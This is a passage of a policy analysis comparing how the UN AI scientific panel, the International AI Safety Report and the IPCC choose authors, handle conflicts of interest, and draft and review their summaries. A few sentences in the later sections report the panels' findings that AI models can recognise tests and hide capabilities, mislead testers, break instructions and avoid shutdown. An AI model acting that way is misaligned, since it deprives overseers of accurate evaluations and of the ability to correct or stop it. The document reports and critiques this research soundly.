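Governments may get the next assessment too late to use it in the stocktake. Negotiators in 2028 would then rely on the Sixth Assessment, which the IPCC completed between 2021 and 2023. A long delay could also affect the content. Skea's paper warned that a later schedule might mean losing authors and relying on outdated literature. Russia called these risks "minimal". But the authors are volunteers with other jobs, and if many left, the delay would change who writes the assessment.

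Disagreement over dates now favours governments that want delay. The panel could reverse this with a default rule, under which the co-chairs' proposed dates would stand unless governments agreed on others. Such a rule would have settled the timetable in Hangzhou. But it would also give the co-chairs considerable power over a question that Skea himself says "rests with the Panel". And any government that lost the argument over dates could still hold up the report again during the line-by-line approval of the summary.

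## Who sits on the AI panels, and who chose them?

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN AI Panel on 12 February 2026 over American objections. It could do this because it can decide by vote, whereas the IPCC's plenary needs consensus to set its timetable. The British government commissioned the chair of the International AI Safety Report, and the chair appoints the writers, so no vote was needed.

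At the IPCC, governments elect the scientists who select the authors. Neither AI body works that way, so a government can't use an election to work against a candidate, as the United States did against the Iranian candidate in 2008. This also means that very few people choose the authors, and outsiders can't easily check their reasons.

### What governments negotiated

UN member states agreed in 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI, and then had to decide who would choose its members. The opening draft, reproduced in a commentary by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), proposed two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to lead the work, and the General Assembly would elect another 40 to support them, with seats divided equally among the UN's regional groups.

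According to Oweke's Council on Foreign Relations article, developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and a loose link that would let them guide the panel's administration and governance. Richer countries, he writes, "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Oweke negotiated for the developing countries, so this is one side's account, but the public statements are consistent with it. When the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025, the EU stressed the panel's scientific independence. Iraq, speaking for the developing countries, stressed sovereignty and "full inclusion" (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*).

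Each side probably had practical reasons as well as principles. Researchers from rich countries tend to do well in open competition, so their governments had less need for a right to nominate. The IPCC's record suggests that such a right wouldn't have guaranteed developing countries more seats, since many of their governments have nominated nobody.

The resolution replaced the two committees with a single panel of 40. The Secretary-General recommends the whole list and the Assembly appoints it, "with due consideration to nominations from Member States". Governments can nominate people, but the Secretary-General does not have to recommend them.

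The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) also sets conditions for the members. They serve three years "in their personal capacity", so they represent neither a government nor an employer. The list can include "no more than two selected candidates of the same nationality or affiliation" and no UN employees. Candidates must provide "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest", including financial, professional and personal ones, and members must disclose them "on an ongoing basis". The opening draft asked for disclosure only with the nomination.

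The resolution doesn't say who evaluates the disclosures, whether the public can see them, or what happens to a member with a conflict. Oweke explains that governments couldn't agree on a fuller set of principles and settled for a vague text. At the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary decides such rules. On the day of the appointments, Britain urged the new members to agree among themselves how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the result.

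Governments also narrowed the panel's subject during the negotiations. The opening paragraph of the second revised draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), used the phrase "non-military domain" to describe the 2024 agreement. In the fourth revision, dated 17 July, the same paragraph limited the panel's activities to that domain, and the resolution kept the limit. The panel therefore can't assess military uses of AI. The drafts don't show which governments wanted this limit or why, so it is impossible to tell whether it was political steering or just a compromise needed to reach agreement.

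### From 2,600 applicants to one list

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. That is about 65 applications for each place, compared with about six nominees per place for the IPCC's Seventh Assessment. Applicants filled in a form and sent a résumé of up to three pages. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* stated that the position is unpaid.

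The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates. Guterres called this an "independent review" in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. That phrase overstates the review's independence, because all three bodies belong to the UN system and the digital office is part of the Secretary-General's own staff.

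The UN says it selected members for expertise, a mix of disciplines, balance of geography and gender, and the inclusion of developing countries. Its FAQ doesn't explain how the reviewers weighed these criteria or how many of the 40 members governments had nominated. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how much developing countries gained from the phrase about "due consideration".

Of the 40 members, 19 are women and 21 are men. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) lists 37 nationalities among them, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists eight of the 40 with posts at American universities, though only two of the eight are on the panel as Americans. The Iranian member, Hoda Heidari, teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and the Senegalese and Latvian members both teach at Princeton.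 Princeton and ETH Zurich have two members each, the most that the resolution allows.

The IPCC has the same difficulty with authors such as Babiker of Saudi Aramco. A scientist who moves abroad may still know her home country's problems well, but a nationality cap doesn't stop institutions in a few countries from supplying many of a panel's members.

### The American vote and the Ukrainian abstention

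The Assembly would normally have approved the list without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded one. Members approved it 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The remaining 72 of the 193 members did not take part.

The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to stick to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She also said that Washington would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained of "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel, as the Inquirer reported.

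The complaint about the mandate came late. When the Assembly created the panel in August 2025, the United States let the resolution pass, though it demanded a vote on a different one that same day. The complaint about transparency is stronger, since the UN has published its criteria but not its reasoning. On the complaint about authoritarian influence, the UN's account of the speech includes no example of a member or decision that an authoritarian government had affected. Three of the 40 members are Chinese or Russian citizens, but that alone doesn't show that either government directs them.

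Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Andrei Neznamov, the expert whom Russia had nominated, because of his ties to Russian institutions and a leading state-owned bank. Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, responsible for what the bank calls human-centric AI, and chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. A senior job at a bank that uses AI and a national role in AI policy are the kind of professional interests that the resolution requires candidates to disclose, though Ukraine, which Russia invaded, also had other reasons to object to a Russian expert.

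Ukraine objected to one name, but the Assembly voted on all 40 together, so Ukraine could only abstain on the whole list. If the Assembly voted on members individually, governments could campaign against a candidate because of their nationality. Voting on the whole list prevents that, but it also protects a member who has a real conflict of interest. Someone else then has to examine the conflict, and the resolution doesn't assign anyone to do it.

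### Company employees on the UN panel

Governments argued over their own influence on the panel, but Oweke reports broad agreement that large technology companies should not influence it. Companies fund much of AI research, and he argues that this tilts the field toward commercial uses and away from studying AI's effects on society.

Yet by his count, four of the 40 hold their main post at a big American technology firm. He doesn't name them, but the UN's list points to four people:

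- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya
- Joëlle Barral, who leads research at Google DeepMind and works in Paris
- Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta
- Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce, who is also a professor at Stanford

Under a broader definition, 11 of the 40 members have some tie to a technology company or, in Neznamov's case, a bank. Román Orús is chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing, which he co-founded, Awa Bousso Dramé runs a company called CoastGIS, and Tuka Alhanai is a founding partner of an AI services firm. Three others have founded technology businesses, among them Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a laboratory in China. The true number may be higher, because short biographies leave out shares, grants and consulting fees.

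Some of these ties matter more than others. A finding that the largest AI models need stricter testing could cost Meta or Google a good deal, but would hardly affect a firm that maps coastlines. Oweke's four are a better guide to the risk on that subject than the 11. The resolution's cap doesn't address that risk. It limits how many members can come from one company but not how many can come from the industry as a whole, and each of the four firms has only one employee on the panel.

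The International Chamber of Commerce had lobbied for industry scientists to take part, arguing that many AI breakthroughs come from companies. The chamber represents business, but its argument is sound up to a point, and former IPCC officials defend oil industry experts in much the same way. The argument supports hearing from these scientists more than giving them seats on the panel. The resolution already lets the panel consult outside experts informally, so members could question a Meta researcher about Meta's models and then write the text themselves.

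Serving in a "personal capacity" is also harder for a company employee than for a tenured professor. The company can't formally instruct her, but it pays her salary and decides on her promotion. Oweke notes that some of the firms have been accused of suppressing their employees' unfavorable research. Members also depend on their employers for time to do the panel's work, since the panel doesn't pay them. Bengio told the Assembly in June that most members had been attending two or three meetings a week, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

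Nobody has shown that a company employee changed a finding. The panel's first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out in July. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) credit the panel with warning that a few firms and advanced economies hold much of the power over AI, and that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. A panel controlled by the companies would have had little reason to stress either point.

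Tucker and colleagues also point out that the report relies heavily on evidence, such as benchmark scores, from developers and groups close to them. This reliance may give companies more influence than panel membership does. A panel with only professors on it would still depend on what companies choose to measure and publish, just as IPCC authors depend on a few institutions' scenarios.

### Undisclosed interests and named donors

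The preliminary report contains no declarations of the members' interests, according to Tucker and colleagues. It names the panel's funders, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not how much each gave or on what conditions. The critics say these omissions are not evidence of capture. They are hardly opponents of the panel, since one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

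The UN says members must disclose their interests and serve in a personal capacity, which "helps to ensure" impartial advice. That is true only if somebody acts on the disclosures. The co-chair Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, told the Assembly in June that the panel had felt pressure from both governments and industry and had "held the line". She may well be right, but listeners could not check her claim without the declarations or an example of the pressure.

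Tucker and colleagues recommend publishing full declarations for every member and setting up a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal. The IPCC's experience supports doing both, since a committee that works in private has done little to reassure its critics. Publishing declarations might deter good candidates from joining an unpaid panel, but 2,600 people applied knowing they would have to disclose their interests to the UN.

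Funding raises a related problem. The resolution directs the Secretary-General to support the panel from existing resources and encourages voluntary contributions, which donors should make public "in the interest of full transparency". Listing the donors' names arguably satisfies this wording, but readers can't judge a donor's importance without knowing how much it gave. At the briefing where Bengio described the panel as independent of any government, he also asked governments to keep paying for meetings like the one members had held in Madrid in April. The request was not improper, since the meetings need funding. Tucker and colleagues suggest pooling the contributions so that no donor can link its money to a particular piece of work.

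Governments tried to limit the UN's own influence as well. According to Oweke, UN agencies compete for mandates and funding, and member states didn't want the digital office to run the panel's secretariat. The resolution therefore called for support from across the UN system. In practice, that office and its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinate the secretariat, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The same three bodies reviewed the applicants. The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that no UN body approves the findings.

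### How the International AI Safety Report recruits its experts

As host of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, Britain commissioned Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report. The UK government (2025) says it agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they find a long-term home for the Report. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the governing rules, which give the chair the final decision on the Report's scope, its wording and who joins the writing group. They include no procedure for electing or replacing him. Britain issued these rules for the first report and intended to review them before later ones, but the 2026 edition describes a similar arrangement.

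That edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), lists 33 writers besides the chair. Most work at universities, think tanks or research groups, and none lists an AI developer as an affiliation. Eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, reviewed the text. The Report gets the companies' knowledge without making their employees authors, much as the UN panel could through outside consultation. Affiliations are an imperfect check on conflicts of interest, though, because an academic can also have grants or investments. The rules call for openness about "the interests of those contributing", but the edition's contributor pages give only names and affiliations.

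Because one person chooses the writers, a shared outlook is at least as great a danger as a financial interest. Several writers come from organizations that specialize in the risks of advanced AI, such as SaferAI and Apollo Research. Bengio also runs LawZero, a nonprofit working on safer AI. Under the IPCC's distinction between bias and conflict of interest, these ties are mostly a matter of bias, and the remedy is a mix of views. The 2026 team has some mix. Sayash Kapoor, a writer, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, have both argued that AI will change society more slowly than many of their colleagues expect. But no rule requires a minimum range of views, so the mix depends on the chair wanting it.

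Governments are represented on the Expert Advisory Panel, which gives the chair technical feedback. According to the abstract of Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the panel has one nominee each from 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Many nominees are officials. At least a dozen of those on the July 2025 list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* worked for ministries or government agencies, though Japan's nominee was the chief technology officer of Sony.

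That list also included a lawyer from the US Commerce Department, but the 2026 edition doesn't name the United States among the nominating countries. Because the nominees only advise, a government that doesn't take part loses its chance to comment but can't hold up publication.

The British government is better placed than any other to influence the Report. Nine of the secretariat's 14 staff work at its AI Security Institute, and the British state owns the copyright. The secretariat advises the chair, Bengio, on whom to recruit and coordinates the edits after the advisory panel comments. The other five staff come from Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, so they are unlikely to check him. The edition states that the writers had "full discretion" over the content, and no evidence contradicts this. Its contributor pages don't mention what the work costs or who pays the writers.

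### The three bodies compared

The table sets the rules for choosing members and writers beside those for IPCC authors.

| | UN AI Panel | International AI Safety Report | IPCC authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | Applicants, through an open call; governments may also nominate | Nobody for the writers; governments for the advisory panel | Governments, observer organizations and the Bureau |
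| Who selects | Secretary-General proposes one list; General Assembly appoints it | The chair, for writers and senior advisers | Bureau of the working group |
| Who can remove | Resolution doesn't say | No stated rule, but the chair decides who is in the writing group | Bureau of the working group, over an unresolved conflict of interest |
| Terms | Three years; nothing on renewal | None set for writers; advisory panel reviewed after each summit | One report |
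| Limits | Two per nationality or affiliation; no UN employees | One advisory nominee per country or organization; none for writers | At least one developing-country author per team, normally two or more |
| Are declarations public? | Not in the first report, though members must disclose | Affiliations only | No; forms are confidential |

The UN panel has the clearest numerical limits, and its members are hard to remove. No government can recall a member, which protects independence well. But the panel has no written procedure for dealing with a serious conflict of interest if one comes to light.

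Governments do have power over the panel as a whole. The resolution lets the Assembly decide, at a review planned for 2027, whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. The members' terms don't end until February 2029, so members who want the panel to survive have some reason not to offend large groups of countries before the review. The IPCC's authors face no comparable deadline, although governments can withhold money for their work or fail to agree on dates for it.

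### One scientist at the head of both

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report. He has also co-chaired the UN AI Panel with Ressa since 3 March 2026, after its members elected them at their first meeting. At least three other UN panel members have worked on the Report. Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany are among its senior advisers, and Balaraman Ravindran is India's nominee to its advisory panel. Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee on the July 2025 list.

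When the same person leads both panels, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups, because both may make the same mistake. A minister who hears that "both international panels" expect rapid progress in AI should not count that as two independent judgments.

Still, only about a tenth of the UN panel's members have a known role in the Report, and Bengio has much less authority on the panel. He can settle the Report's wording, but on the panel he has to persuade 39 colleagues he didn't choose. Ressa described the panel's text as the product of compromise toward the center, "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". If the 36 members with no known role in the Report accepted one of its findings, that would still give it some support. Even two panels with no members in common would draw on much of the same research, including the companies' own tests,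 so their agreement wouldn't be fully independent either.

Influence over the report's emphasis is more plausible than influence over particular findings. Tucker and colleagues find that the preliminary report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the everyday harms of existing systems, an order that matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They say they don't doubt anyone's integrity. Bengio's account to the Assembly answers part of the criticism. He said that the panel as a whole had chosen its seven working groups, whose subjects include jobs, human rights and child safety, and that members had picked the groups they wanted to join. But this doesn't explain how the panel decided which subjects to put first in the report.

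The Report narrowed its 2026 edition to emerging risks from the most capable systems, dropping topics such as bias, privacy and copyright, to complement broader efforts like the UN panel. This reduces duplication, but the remaining overlap will mostly be on advanced AI, the subject on which Bengio's views are best known. The panel could make its agreement with the Report more informative by having members with no role in the Report draft the panel's passages on advanced AI, and by naming those members.

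## Who writes and approves the AI panels' summaries?

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026, and the UN AI Panel released its Preliminary Report on 1 July. Each opens with a three-page executive summary. The UN panel has not said who wrote its summary, but readers would know if it named the members who drafted each passage. Experts made the final decisions on both reports, and no government had to approve any of the text. Governments therefore couldn't delete findings as they did in Berlin in 2014, but they also have less reason to feel bound by the result.

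### The UN panel's summary

The United Nations report credits the panel's 40 members as its authors and gives them full discretion over the content. It doesn't identify who drafted the executive summary or describe a separate vote or meeting to approve it.

UN staff had some part in the writing. The report lists three people from the United Nations University under "Editing and Drafting Support", and a footnote explains that they answer to the panel on substance and to the university on administrative matters. The report also lists nine rapporteurs from UN bodies, including UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and the human rights office. It doesn't explain what they did, and the footnote doesn't cover them. They may have written first drafts or only taken notes.

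The United Nations says that it doesn't review or approve the panel's findings, but that the secretariat gives "substantive support" when the panel asks for it. Both statements can be true if UN staff helped with the text and the panel then decided what to keep.

Two passages suit the UN's interests. In one, the panel calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. In the other, it suggests that the Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund on AI may help poorer countries build capacity. Panel members may well have written both, since people who volunteer for a UN panel tend to believe in the UN. But readers would have more reason to trust these passages if they knew who drafted them.

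The report does not describe any stage at which governments read a draft. The co-chairs briefed the General Assembly in June, and all 193 member states received the finished report before a UN conference on AI governance in Geneva, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). As UN "experts on mission", panel members have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.

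The report also doesn't describe any review by companies, though several panel members work for them. A box on open-source AI names models from about a dozen developers, including Meta, Google and Sberbank, which each employ a panel member. All three are reasonable examples, and the box mostly cites the developers' own papers and posts. But without a record of who drafted the box or commented on it, outsiders can't tell whether those members played any part in their employers' inclusion.

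The panel describes the report as a "broad consensus" and doesn't expect any member to endorse every point. Ressa told reporters that the panel included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus. Neither statement explains how the panel measured consensus, or what happened if five members objected to a sentence. The report contains no signed dissents.

It does record disagreements in the research. For example, employment has fallen by about 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect. This helps policymakers judge the evidence on jobs, but it doesn't show which of the panel's conclusions its own members doubted.

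### The Safety Report's summary

Bengio and colleagues describe their review in more detail. Outside specialists read early drafts of the Safety Report. A consolidated draft then went to the advisory panel that governments nominate, to the senior advisers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate". Governments and companies could therefore see the text and ask for changes, but couldn't require them. Bengio and colleagues don't specify whether the consolidated draft included the executive summary.

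The report is also vague about who signs off. The writers "jointly had full discretion", while the chair, Bengio, has "ultimate responsibility". If they disagreed about a sentence, the rules Britain issued for the first report would let Bengio decide. According to a disclaimer, the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair or anyone in the writing and advisory groups. As with the UN panel, readers can't find out who disagreed with what.

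The summary is more open about uncertainty over the future. Bengio and colleagues write that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically. Experts who disagree about which outcome is most likely could all sign such a passage, but it gives a minister little help in choosing between the three.

Five of the roughly 30 civil society groups that reviewed the draft also employ one of its writers: SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Alan Turing Institute and the Carnegie Endowment. Different people presumably wrote and reviewed the draft, but review by a writer's colleagues is a weaker test than review by outsiders.

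Neither body mentions publishing its review comments. This matters most for comments from the 18 companies that read the Safety Report's draft, because the report assesses how well AI developers manage risks. Leaked comments on an IPCC draft revealed that OPEC had tried to remove a finding about fossil fuel reserves. If an AI company made a similar request, readers would not know unless the comments were published or leaked.

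The British and Indian ministers for AI each wrote a foreword to the Safety Report. India's minister said in his that fair access to computing power and data is essential. The forewords let both governments state their priorities without presenting them as the experts' findings.

### From the chapters to the summary

A summary can differ from its chapters even without government involvement. The UN panel writes in its governance chapter that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems "remain underdeveloped", but in its executive summary it writes that such methods "are lacking". The second wording is slightly stronger, because "underdeveloped" implies that some methods exist. However, the panel also describes keeping AI agents controllable as an unsolved problem in its security chapter, so the summary claims no more than the report as a whole.

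The chapter's sentence has thin support, a single 2015 paper on corrigibility, the problem of designing an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. The paper can show that researchers had recognized the problem by 2015, but not that it remains unsolved. The report cites newer sources on related subjects such as deception, and an outside reviewer might have asked for a newer one on control itself.

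The summary also makes the finding more prominent. In the governance chapter it is the last clause of one bullet point, while in the summary it introduces a passage about AI agents that break instructions, avoid shutdown and mislead testers. But the summary's section on risks starts with documented harms, such as deepfake abuse and deaths linked to chatbots. This partly answers the complaint by Tucker and colleagues that the report puts catastrophic risk first.

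The language was stronger still at the launch. The United Nations (2026) press release quoted Bengio as saying that science can't guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm" as it becomes more capable. Ressa said the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" were too high. The summary is more cautious. It warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the management of its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and it doesn't mention the species. The co-chairs are entitled to their views, but newspapers print their statements beside the findings, and nobody has claimed that the other 38 members agreed to those statements.

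Amandeep Gill, whose office coordinates the secretariat, claimed in the same press release that the report's findings on inequality were "independently verified". The report describes no verification by anyone outside the panel.

The Safety Report has about eight pages on loss of control, more than on any of its seven other risks. A related finding, that AI models can tell when people are testing them, appears at the front of both reports. Bengio and colleagues write that this has become more common, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. In its chapter, the UN panel writes more tentatively that models "may understand when they are being tested" and could then hide what they can do, either because humans told them to or by their own choice.

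The UN summary goes further than both. It describes models' growing ability to recognize tests and to produce misleading results "that would favour their continued operation". This combines two separate findings in the chapter, one about models recognizing tests and one about models lying to avoid shutdown. The combined claim may be correct, but it needs its own evidence.

Both summaries also use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late. The UN panel cites the Safety Report in discussing it, so their agreement on this point is not fully independent.

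Other differences look like haste:

| Subject | In the UN report's chapters | In its executive summary |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of work | Roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940 | "Over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new" |
| Automated laboratories | More than ten times the data throughput in materials discovery | More than a tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery |

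In the first row, the summary omits the country and changes the year. In the second, it replaces data with discoveries, but a laboratory can produce ten times as much data without finding new materials ten times as fast. Both mistakes make AI look more beneficial, while the changes on control and testing make it look more dangerous. The errors therefore don't suggest that anyone was pushing the summary in one direction. A line-by-line reading is good at catching such mistakes, whoever does it.

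The summary has no references to the chapters, so anyone who wants to check it has to search the full text. The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* offers the summary in all six official UN languages but the full report only in English and French. People who read only Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish therefore can't check the summary against the full report.

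### Seventeen weeks

The UN panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its report 17 weeks later. The two rounds of review for the IPCC's report on cities take 16 weeks. The UN panel also held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, which left no room for review on that scale. It describes its report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", so most outside scrutiny will come after publication.

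The panel has a good reason to be quick. Its report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would double ten times over a six-year IPCC cycle, to about a thousand times its starting value. The systems assessed at the start of a six-year report would be out of use by the time it was published.

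A yearly report can still have outside review. The Safety Report's first two editions came out about a year apart, and specialists, government nominees, companies and civil society groups reviewed the second. The UN panel's next annual report is due for a meeting in New York in May 2027, ten months after the first. An eight-week open review with published replies would take less than a fifth of those ten months.

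The panel's thematic briefs are harder to review than its annual reports because it plans to issue them as urgent subjects arise. Oweke writes in his Council on Foreign Relations article that the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the reports. The panel hasn't published a review procedure for the briefs. Subjects under consideration include the environment, child safety, the legal system and financial markets. A brief on child safety could affect companies that run chatbots, including Meta and Google, and newspapers would probably report it as the finding of the whole UN panel.

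A few outside experts with no stake in the subject would catch many mistakes if they had two weeks to comment. Governments review the IPCC's Technical Papers without approving them, so even a short document can be reviewed.

### How governments received the reports

Because governments had no veto, the UN panel could publish statements that an IPCC-style plenary would probably have fought over. The panel reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China 15%. It warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture". It also cites a study of 37 countries in which language models gave better ratings to countries with tighter control of the media. Line-by-line approval would probably have removed some of this, since governments in Berlin deleted figures that only grouped countries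 by income.

A plenary would also have caught some overreach. The panel promises to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", yet it writes that agentic AI "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. These are recommendations, even if many readers will agree with them. IPCC delegates watch for such language, as Germany did in Interlaken.

The main drawback of leaving governments out is that they can ignore the text more easily. According to the UN report's disclaimer, nothing in the report represents the official position of any government or affects a state's position on any multilateral agreement. The Safety Report's disclaimer likewise separates the report's contents from the views of the governments that supported it. Negotiators can remind a minister that her delegation approved a sentence in an IPCC summary, but they can't do so with either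 AI report.

The United States backed the first edition of the Safety Report but declined to back the second, according to *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, a commentary critical of the decision. The commentary reports that Bengio confirmed this. By his account, the United States had commented on earlier versions, and its reason for declining is unclear.

"Backing" is a loose term here, because no government approves the report. Countries take part by nominating an adviser, which doesn't commit them to any of the findings. China and Saudi Arabia both nominated one, for example, but may not accept what the experts wrote about AI risks. The United States could therefore distance itself from the findings simply by staying out. After approving the IPCC's 2018 summary, it had to put a statement on record to do so.

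The UN panel presented its findings to governments at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6–7 July, five days after releasing the report. The European Union supported an independent scientific baseline, while the United States spoke only at working level, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing from the American think tank Brookings. The United States had already skipped the dialogue's launch in 2025 and made an opposing statement at the UN Security Council, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*.

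These reactions concern the UN's role more than the panel's findings. A government can support a scientific baseline without accepting that reliable methods of control are lacking, or send a low-level delegation without rejecting that finding. Governments didn't have to adopt the report, so they never had to take a position on its findings.

The meeting may still have provided one benefit of an approval session, the chance for delegates to question the panel. More than 30 of its 40 members planned to attend. Delegates could question them much as the Kenyan delegate questioned the IPCC's authors in Madrid, but had no power to delete anything. The panel has also said that it will take the dialogue's outcomes into account and is ready to take on new tasks from member states. Governments may therefore influence what the next report covers, even though they can't edit it.

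### The Oxford proposal

While governments were still negotiating the UN panel's design, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed giving states a limited say over the text. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, their paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, divided the work between experts and a council of states. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government would draft the annual report, drawing on reports from four working groups. The committee would routinely include every credible position.

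The General Assembly would elect 40 member states to the council for three-year terms. Any of them could add a dissenting footnote to the report, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority. The council would then approve the finished report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote. Separate councils for industry and civil society could also add footnotes, if their members agreed unanimously.

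This would remove the IPCC's greatest weakness, because the experts' wording would stand unless a large majority voted to change it. A government that wanted to delete a true sentence would need the votes of 26 other states, and couldn't succeed just by holding out longer than everyone else on the last night.

But Morse and colleagues' proposal lacks the IPCC's greatest strength, because it doesn't require amendments to match the evidence or let the authors refuse them. Twenty-seven states could therefore insert a claim that the experts considered false. The developing countries' bloc has 134 of the UN's 193 members, so it would hold about 28 of the 40 seats if the council had the same proportions. The bloc is often divided, as the dispute over the IPCC's timetable shows, so it would seldom vote together on a sentence. Adding the IPCC's rule that a summary must stay consistent with the chapters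 would reduce the danger.

The council could also fail to approve a report, since 14 states could block a two-thirds majority. The proposal doesn't explain what would happen then. It cites similar councils for civil aviation and nuclear energy, but those mostly appoint experts, approve safety standards and deal with budgets. Their record shows that a small council of states can govern a technical field, but not that it would edit a scientific summary well.

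The General Assembly didn't create the council of states proposed in the Oxford plan, but the UN panel could still adopt other parts of the plan, because the resolution that set up the panel doesn't prescribe its working methods. Under the plan, working groups would publish their reports as preliminary drafts and finalize them after consulting the expert committee. The panel could likewise publish its thematic briefs as drafts for outside experts to comment on. It could also let its members add signed footnotes, so readers would know who disagreed with a finding and why.

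### Safeguards on the text

The table covers the safeguards the IPCC uses, along with government approval and signed dissents. "Unknown" means the body's account of its process doesn't mention the safeguard, so the safeguard may exist without being public.

| Safeguard | UN AI Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Experts have the last word on wording | Present | Present; the chair has ultimate responsibility |
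| Line-by-line approval by governments | Absent | Absent |
| Government comments on a draft | Unknown | Present, through nominated advisers |
| Outside expert review before publication | Unknown; the panel may consult experts informally | Present |
| Published comments and replies | Unknown | Unknown |
| Review editors | Unknown | Unknown |
| References from the summary to the chapters | Absent | Absent |
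| Standard terms for confidence | Absent | Unknown |
| Signed dissents | Absent | Absent |
| Written list of late changes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Outside observers at drafting meetings | Unknown | Unknown |
| Full report published with the summary | Present, in two of the summary's six languages | Present |
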